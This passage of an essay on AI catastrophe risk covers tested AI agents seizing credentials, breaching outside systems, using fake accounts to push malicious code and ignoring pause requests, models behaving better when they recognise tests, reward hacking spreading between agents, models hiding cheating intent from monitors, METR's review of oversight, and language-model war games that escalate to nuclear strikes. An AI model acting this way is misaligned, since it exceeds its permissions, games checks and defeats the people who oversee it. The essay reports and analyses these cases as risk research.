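Sceptics think the episode sounds worse than it was. The computer scientist Cal Newport points out that OpenAI had taken a model without the standard guardrails against hacking, combined it with coding software, and asked it to carry out attacks. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten that takes the danger seriously, lists the same mitigating factors. OpenAI later found that models were more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in such tests when run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls. Nothing permanent happened, either. Hugging Face cut the agents off, many of them stopped when their runs ended, and OpenAI quarantined the model.

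Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2026) that the models never abandoned their assigned goal and merely pursued it in an unexpected way. That description is fair but not very comforting, because Carlsmith's argument applies even if an AI sticks to its task, as long as it chooses means its makers would have forbidden.

### Incidents in other tests, and models that recognize tests

On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported similar trouble with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately on and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people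 and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that at one point the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

Anthropic found four more cases in tests that one of its partners had built. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error had put it online, and it gained access to outside companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed the fourth, which dated from January. Staff found it only in August, while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, which suggests that such incidents are rare, although this one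 went unnoticed for seven months.

In those four cases, Claude had good reason to think that nothing it attacked was real. That makes its conduct less alarming, but if a model's behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is being tested, tests are a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of situations it thinks are real, never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, and recognizes 90% of tests. Its developers would see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of tests, a tenth of the rate in real situations.

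Models may recognize when they are being tested, which already makes it hard to tell whether their behavior is improving. Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether the newer models did so because of better training or because they recognized that they were being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

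### Cheating that spreads between agents

The Hugging Face agents influenced one another, but we can't tell how much because nobody can rerun the incident without the message board. To isolate the effect, Sumer Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

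Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34%) still cheated.

Vaid also put agents into networks of 256, in which each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating could also carry over to a new problem within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

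Other results are more encouraging. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the carry-over almost disappeared. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In one experiment, a lone cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat without a warning, but only 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a competing OpenAI model.

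The experiments used one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Even so, the results weaken one of Carlsmith's reasons for optimism. He expected testing to reveal many faults before release, but a developer who tested these models one at a time would have concluded that they seldom cheat. The agents often treated the word "accepted" in the record as permission, as an employee might after seeing colleagues get paid for padded expenses. Their reasoning suggests no hostility to their users.

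### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report is the most detailed public attempt by a developer to show that this pathway is under control. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that tests have missed, that known misalignment does little expected harm, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from any remaining misalignment. The company still raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, points out.

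Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), checked this reasoning in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess is that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Unlike Anthropic, they attribute the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the company's safeguards or alignment training.

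They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version gave them the impression that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude from the published evidence.

The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

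This review is good news only because current models seem too weak to take over. A model that weak is safe whatever its goals are, but this protection shrinks as models become more capable, and METR estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before. In Carlsmith's terms, the risk was low in July because premise 5 was unlikely to hold, while premise 3 remained an open question.

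### Whether machines need a will to survive

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long thought this whole chain of reasoning is misconceived. In a 2019 essay, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. In their view, evolution gave humans and other animals a drive to survive, which led them to compete for power, but AI did not evolve that way and will have no such drive unless somebody builds one in. Carlsmith lists the essay among the objections he set out to take into account.

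The usual reply comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who debated LeCun the same year. Russell argued that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it has no survival instinct. LeCun answered that the reason disappears once the robot has delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

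The Hugging Face incident supports each of them on a different point. The agents showed very little concern for themselves. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to wreck their own runs, because the results might help the others. LeCun was right that a survival drive doesn't come automatically with intelligence. But the same agents seized credentials and administrator access on systems they should not have touched, so they did not need a survival drive to seek power. On the question of foolish designers, OpenAI's designers had set a narrow goal and believed that the agents could not escape.

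### Whether training will remove the faults

Many engineers see these incidents as ordinary bugs that developers can find and train away. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he thinks current methods will be enough. Researchers once feared they would have to get alignment right at the first attempt. He argues that they can fail many times and learn, since progress is smooth and no single new model will give anyone a decisive advantage. Models trained on human writing also understand human values far better than people expected in 2019. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of AI extinction risk from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

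OpenAI's response to the July incident fits this view. It now trains models to stop and report when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from unknown agents. But training had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that the training then reinforced them. Attempts to fix such faults can also fail. Vaid cites earlier work in which researchers penalized models for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped stating the intention in their reasoning.

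Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agrees that developers can improve their safeguards step by step, but says they are still working "on easy mode" because people can judge most of what today's models do. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, expects many methods to stop working once models are far beyond human ability. Nobody has been able to test this yet. The record of fixing bugs is therefore good evidence about the next model or two, but much poorer evidence about systems whose work developers can't check.

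### Whether a misaligned system could win

A misaligned AI system can seek power and fail to take control from humans. Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) therefore treats the claim that some AI systems will seek power separately from the claim that this will permanently disempower humanity. Hadshar found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in their instructions, and good theoretical reasons to expect power-seeking, but no public example of a misaligned system seeking power. She called the evidence concerning but inconclusive. The July incident is arguably such an example, but it adds little support for the claim about permanent disempowerment.

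The comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate depends on humans because humans are cleverer, also does little to support the argument. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. People also choose how to build and train AI, whereas chimpanzees did not design humans.

People who believe in the danger reply that humanity might face many AI systems rather than one. Rendall and colleagues, citing a 2024 survey of the arguments by the philosophers Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, note that AI systems can copy themselves and so might come to outnumber people as well as outperform them. Carlsmith adds that copies could coordinate better than human groups and could gain much of their power peacefully, by selling useful services or paying people to work for them.

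The message board offers a first look at how well agents cooperate. METR concludes that together they reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. They also got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause and spent days on a scoring rule that did not exist. Most importantly, they ran on OpenAI's computers and stopped when their runs ended. To keep running after its owners tried to shut it down, a system would need chips and electricity that nobody could take away. No known AI system has come close to that, which is the best reason to treat premise 5 as far from certain.

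### What the lack of binding rules adds

All these incidents happened during testing, before most AI laws take effect, and no law clearly required OpenAI to monitor the tests that went wrong. OpenAI now requires its staff to monitor any model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it trains or is tested with access to tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. A company can evidently correct itself without a regulator, even when that means delaying major work. But it can also relax its rules when a rival catches up, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

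Weak rules matter most in the middle of Carlsmith's chain, where developers decide whether to use a system they are unsure about and competition pushes them to go ahead. If binding rules cut premise 4 from 65% to 50% and premise 5 from 40% to 30%, again using invented figures, the total would fall from 5.1% to 3.0%. According to Transformer, Russell believes that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. Greenblatt has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could lower the risk from misalignment to 7%, which would still be very high by the standards of any other industry.

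The lack of rules also limits what people can learn from a near miss. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate and shared data generously. But it chose the period they could examine, and the two sides agreed in advance on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The investigators had six days on site and could not question the model mainly responsible. Their remit did not cover how its behaviour arose in training or whether it would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and The Decoder reports that METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst. At present each company decides whether to do this and how much the public may read. Anthropic, for example, redacted evidence from METR's study of the company's research.

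METR's investigators, who worked by invitation, write that they knew their report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after the next incident. They say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Air accident investigators don't face this pressure because they don't depend on airlines to invite them back.

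## How military competition in AI could lead to nuclear war

AI could lead to nuclear war without being misaligned or even very capable. Governments already have nuclear weapons, so AI would only have to make them more likely to misjudge a crisis. This pathway therefore doesn't depend on AI systems being able to overpower humanity, which is the most doubtful step in the argument about loss of control. The most doubtful step here is the claim that nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would probably survive one.

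AI could make nuclear war more likely by leaving leaders too little time to think, by making a rival's strength harder to judge, or by leading one country to believe it must attack before another gets too far ahead. These routes depend on different conditions, and evidence for one is often of little use in judging the others.

### Less time to decide

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) estimates that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and decide how to respond. Hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled navigation to evade sensors and defences, could cut this to less than ten minutes. People under such pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, US officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days, but had time to drop them.

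Militaries might respond by automating more of their nuclear command. Rendall and colleagues cite as a precedent the Soviet "dead hand", a system for retaliating even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. They suggest automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Software could also do harm when people still make the launch decision. Officers with four minutes to check a warning may accept what the screen shows, and an adversary may have tampered with the display.

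This route leads to nuclear war only if a warning is wrong, nobody catches the error in time, and leaders believe it is too dangerous to wait. The last condition is doubtful for the United States, which could retaliate from its missile submarines days after an attack. Shorter warning times matter most to countries that doubt their weapons would survive a first strike, but they would matter to every nuclear power if AI made submarines easy to find.

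The crisis could also start as somebody else's war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, write the chance that smaller wars lead to one between great powers as a product:

$$P = R_{\text{war}} \times R_{\text{inv}} \times R_{\text{esc}} \times (1 - R_{\text{de}})$$

The terms stand for how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join on opposite sides, how often their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and how often someone defuses that pressure. Kempkey and colleagues don't put numbers on them, but the last term shows why time matters. If faster weapons reduced the share of dangerous confrontations that diplomats defuse from 99% to 98%, hardly anyone would notice the change, but the risk of war would double. Kempkey and colleagues say that one reason no Cold War proxy war became a great-power war is that leaders could talk to each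 other and had hours to decide.

### Misjudging a rival's strength

In a 1995 paper, the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational countries ever fight. War destroys things both sides value, so both should prefer a deal that divides the disputed prize roughly according to their military strength. Fearon's two main answers are that countries hide or exaggerate their strength and that they can't always trust each other to keep a bargain. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies both answers to AI.

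Hidden strength can cause a war. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Country A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, so it expects 60 from fighting and will accept no less in a settlement. Country B thinks A's chance is only 40%, so it expects 50 from fighting and will concede no more than 50. No division satisfies both, because their estimates differ by 30 points and their combined cost of war is only 20.

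A full nuclear exchange would do each side far more harm than any territory could justify, so disagreement about who would win could not by itself make fighting attractive. Leaders would also have to underestimate the harm, for example by assuming that the war would stay conventional or that they could destroy most of the enemy's missiles first.

AI could encourage both kinds of error. Satellites can't count a model's abilities the way they count bombers and missile silos, and Rendall and colleagues note that even the published tests are often wrong. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. AI Frontiers gives the example of the 1950s, when Americans believed first in a "bomber gap" and then in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Neither gap existed, but both beliefs contributed to the Cuban crisis. Americans could easily make similar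 mistakes about software, which is harder to observe than bombers and missiles.

### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

Fearon's other answer is that countries sometimes can't be held to their promises. A country about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all others, may promise not to exploit it, but nobody could enforce that promise afterwards. Its rival might then prefer to fight while the two are still evenly matched. Historians and political scientists call this preventive war.

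A preventive attack over AI would require leaders to believe that superintelligence is close and would give its owner such a lead. They would also have to know roughly how far their rival had got, have a way to stop it, and fear the rival's success more than nuclear retaliation. Rendall and colleagues doubt that several of these conditions would be met. They expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. Clear evidence that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion might lead a government to take a similar risk.

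Such evidence could leave little time for diplomacy. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage argues that AI could transform the strategic balance within weeks or months. The Cold War powers took many years to develop the doctrines, hotlines and habits that kept them from attacking each other.

Some strategists hope that the threat of attack could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which countries don't try to dominate AI because they expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that this threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the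 other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for striking. If this is right, a preventive attack is less likely, but the fear of one is also less likely to keep the peace.

Taiwan could change this calculation because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory. A country could damage its rival's AI programme by acting there, without bombing the rival's homeland. If Chinese leaders thought that American companies were using Taiwanese chips to build a decisive lead, they could blockade the island to cut off the supply. American leaders might fear that China would seize the factories.

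A blockade of Taiwan would not affect chips already installed in American data centres, however, and an intelligence explosion driven by better software could run on those. Taiwan is therefore a more plausible cause of war if both sides expect the contest to last years than if one of them expects a breakthrough within months. The dispute over the island is also much older than the competition over AI, so this pathway includes only the danger which that competition adds.

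### War games between language models

The best-known early study of how AI models behave in simulated crises is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each run, eight copies of the same model ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day a country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations and ran each combination ten times.

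In Rivera and colleagues' war game, no model de-escalated the situation to a statistically significant degree, even in the neutral scenario, which began without a conflict. GPT-3.5 was the most aggressive of the four models with safety training, and nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of its actions in the neutral scenario. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. For a version of GPT-4 without safety training, nuclear strikes made up about 7% of actions, and it once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept, since the prompts were simple and the countries had conflicting goals from the start.

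Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in a longer and more realistic game in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. In every turn, each side predicted its opponent's next move, announced its own, and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was accidental.

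At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In the other game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, which the accident rule raised to all-out war.

No model ever made even a minimal concession, though all of them could reduce their level of violence. Threats also worked badly. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all of those it played against other models. When it faced defeat by a fixed date, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time.

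Later experiments show how much the results depend on the set-up. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power on the last move of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. All three studies tested GPT-5.2.

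| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a superpower for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a superpower that will lose if time runs out | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a written crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Choose the last move against a defenceless opponent | 93–100% of runs |

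Some of the difference arises because each game involves many decisions. A model that used nuclear weapons in 2% of its decisions would use them at least once in about 28% of games lasting 16 turns, the average in Payne's tournament. GPT-5.2 used them in 64% of its games overall, so the pressures built into the scenarios must explain much of the rest.

The models' answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question about a crisis scenario five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. For 24% of the questions, its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Touchent found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt unchanged and in English.

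Games like these can't show how likely states are to fight. The models had no cities to lose, no generals who might refuse an order, and no voters. Payne's prompts described one leader as tolerant of risk, and every game had to end with a winner. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious. The models in these studies are also well behind today's most capable ones.

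The experiments are better evidence about AI advisers. Officials who ask a model for options may get a nuclear threat or a diplomatic proposal depending on how the question mentions a deadline, and may get a different answer if they ask again. A model that passes a multiple-choice test under calm conditions could still give reckless advice late in a crisis. This could cause a war only if officials used such a model in a real crisis and their leader followed its advice.

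### Maven and the Minab school strike

The Iran war of 2026 is the best real-world evidence of how AI changes the pace of fighting. The US military used Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir that helps find and select targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to AI Frontiers, US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks.

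On the first day, 28 February, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Press reports say at least 123 of the dead were children. Trump publicly blamed Iran before the Pentagon finished its investigation.

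It is still uncertain how the school became a target. The military opened an independent investigation in March but delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by late November.

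Most of the public account comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in the unpublished review. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeats these findings, but its headline mentions only AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision.

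These accounts are compatible. Software may have recommended a target based on old data, and a person with too little time or too few colleagues may have approved it. If so, the Minab strike is more worrying for people who rely on human control than a fully autonomous strike would have been, because a human was in control and the missiles still hit a school.

The mistaken strike on a school at Minab is weaker evidence about nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers points out that militaries want AI to find moving targets quickly, whereas nuclear plans mostly concern large targets chosen in advance. But a conventional war between nuclear powers could involve thousands of AI-assisted strikes a week. A similar mistake could hit an early-warning radar or a command post, and the other side might take it for the start of a nuclear attack.

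### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Maven was reportedly using Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of its models.

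The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

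The case shows that a government can put heavy pressure on a developer that tries to limit what its models do in war. Rival developers can see what happened to Anthropic and may ask for fewer limits. The case doesn't show that anyone planned to give Claude a role in launching nuclear weapons, since the dispute concerned other uses.

The government's argument also had merit. A military can't safely depend on software that its supplier might change or restrict during a war, and the appeals court accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Many people would also rather have elected officials than a company decide what an army may do. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objects to leaving the decision to either the Pentagon or Silicon Valley. It wants Congress to set limits by law, starting with a requirement for human control.

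### Why nuclear deterrence might survive AI

Deterrence fails if one side can destroy the other's nuclear weapons before they are used. Some analysts worry that AI will undermine deterrence by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by perfecting missile defence. In an essay that Rendall and colleagues cite, Fearon argues that defenders could use countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

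Even if AI made each missile submarine easy to find, an attacker might well miss one. Suppose a country has ten at sea and an AI-guided search has a 95% chance of finding each. If the searches succeed or fail independently, the attacker finds all ten only about 60% of the time, and a single missed submarine could destroy many cities. No sane leader would accept those odds. The odds would change if one breakthrough exposed all ten at once. Even an unfounded fear of such a breakthrough could make a country quicker to fire in a crisis.

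Most nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of launch decisions. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements by seven of the nine, all but North Korea and Israel. The American promise, which the Trump administration reaffirmed in May 2026, is one of the broadest. It is to keep a human "in the loop" both for informing the president's decisions and for carrying them out, while India's covers only the decisions themselves.

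AI Frontiers argues that these promises were easy to make because no leader would hand the most important decision of their life to AI, and that authoritarian rulers would be even less willing to. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The argument is a convincing reason to doubt that China or the United States will automate a launch, but it applies less well to a weak state whose leader expects to die in the first strike. A 2022 North Korean law, for example, provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system.

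The promises are also vague. According to the Arms Control Association, nuclear powers have no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and the major ones are not discussing how to enforce human control. Some versions of the pledge would permit a system in which a person has three minutes to approve a computer's recommendation.

AI could also make nuclear war less likely. Rendall and colleagues mention that it might help monitor arms control agreements and be less prone than people to the emotions and biases that distort judgement in a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) suggests using AI to strengthen human oversight and to predict when equipment will need maintenance. A system that correctly identified a false alarm would give leaders back some of the time they had lost to faster weapons. The war games are a reason not to count on this yet, because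 the models' advice about nuclear war could change when they were asked again.

### Whether nuclear war could end humanity

A nuclear war could kill more people than any event in history without being an existential catastrophe. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND considered it unlikely that a nuclear war would kill everyone, even if AI started it, because people are so numerous and live in so many places. They found engineered disease harder to dismiss as an extinction threat.

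Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from hunger. According to the theory of nuclear winter, soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated in the journal *Nature Food* that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. They assumed that countries would stop trading food.

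Critics doubt that so much soot would rise high enough. Jon Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a regional war and found that most of the soot would stay lower in the atmosphere, where rain removes it within weeks. Robock and others replied that the simulated area had too little to burn. The death toll also depends on what survivors do. Governments could save a great many people by continuing to trade, giving people the grain now fed to animals and switching to hardier crops.

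Even under the five-billion estimate, about three billion people would survive, some of them in places such as New Zealand where food production would fall less. Extinction is therefore improbable. It is harder to say whether civilization would recover, because no society has ever lost most of its trade, industry and government at the same time as the rest of the world. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about one in a thousand over the next century, compared with one in ten for misaligned AI.

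Suppose, using invented and very pessimistic figures, that competition in AI adds five percentage points to the chance of a major nuclear war this century, and that one such war in fifty would lead to extinction or permanent collapse. The added existential risk is 0.1 percentage points. That is an enormous danger by ordinary standards, and the war would be worth preventing even if recovery were certain. But a risk of this size contributes little to the high estimates of existential risk that dominate the public debate.

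War could matter more through its effect on other pathways, even if no nuclear weapon exploded. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that a country at war might deploy AI systems before making them safe, give them more authority to replace exhausted or missing staff, and find it harder to notice when the systems went wrong. They regard this as the most speculative part of their work, but it is plausible because governments at war have often accepted risks that they would have refused in peacetime.

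### Arms control or company regulation

Laws on civilian AI would do little to reduce most of these risks, because they usually exempt national defence, as the EU's AI Act does. A law requiring OpenAI or Google to test its models for catastrophic risks would not make hypersonic missiles slower or keep military target lists up to date.

Arms control addresses these dangers more directly. Nuclear powers could agree on what human control means, promise not to hack one another's command systems, or set a minimum time for deciding on a launch. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns of a more dangerous era without new restraints, as the United States, China and Russia all try to upgrade their arsenals. Any limits on AI would be hard to verify, so *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* also recommends limits that each country imposes on itself. Brundage notes that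 outsiders can see large data centres but probably can't tell whether the chips are doing civilian or military work. He has some hope for combining inspections with chips that can report what they are running.

Regulating companies would most clearly help to avert a preventive attack, because the feared advantage would come from frontier models that private laboratories build. Rules that slowed those laboratories and let outsiders see their progress would give a rival country less reason to expect a sudden decisive lead. The rules would have to bind both sides, or at least be visible to both, because a country that slowed down alone might become more afraid of the other.

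## Whether small groups could use AI to cause a catastrophe

Only nine governments have nuclear weapons, which makes arms control conceivable. If AI gave comparable power to a cult, a criminal gang or a single embittered scientist, there would be too many parties to negotiate with. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this danger misuse. A perfectly obedient model could make it worse, because the harm comes from what the user wants and the AI may be working as designed.

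Misuse by small groups depends more directly on the lack of rules than the other pathways do, because it may need only one developer to release one model carelessly, however careful its rivals are. A preventive war requires at least two governments, and a loss of control requires a series of failures.

### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. OpenAI reports that, in a test, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

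None of these safeguards works once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone with enough computing power can then run a private copy and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The European Commission can order a company to recall a model, but the company can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep a model's weights private, however dangerous the model is.

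Wide access increases the risk even if hardly anyone is malicious. Suppose one person in a million would use a weapon of mass murder if they could. The chance that at least one person uses it is then about 0.01% if 100 people have access, 1% if 10,000 do, and 63% if a million do.

Open release also has benefits. Outside researchers can examine the model, hospitals can use it without sending patients' data to a technology company, and no single firm controls who has access. For a model that can't help much with mass murder, these benefits easily outweigh the risk.

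Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that countries that drop safety rules to win a race become less secure, because AI abilities spread too fast for any lead to last. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. In the medium term, he expects deregulation to bring biological weapons within reach of groups with modest resources. But rapid spread also weakens the case for national rules. If foreign developers can match a dangerous American model within a year or so, a US ban on publishing its weights merely delays the publication of similar ones, and the delay helps only if defenders use it.

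### The steps between intent and catastrophe

Kempkey and colleagues break the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into three factors:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{attempt rate} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{severity}$$

They think AI will probably raise the first two, partly because a lone attacker can get advice from it without the risk of recruiting an accomplice. They are less sure that it will raise severity, since someone still has to carry out the attack in the physical world.

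A small group that wanted to cause mass death would have to learn how, obtain materials, produce a weapon that works and spread it. Defences would also have to fail, including the police who might catch the group and the doctors who might contain an outbreak.

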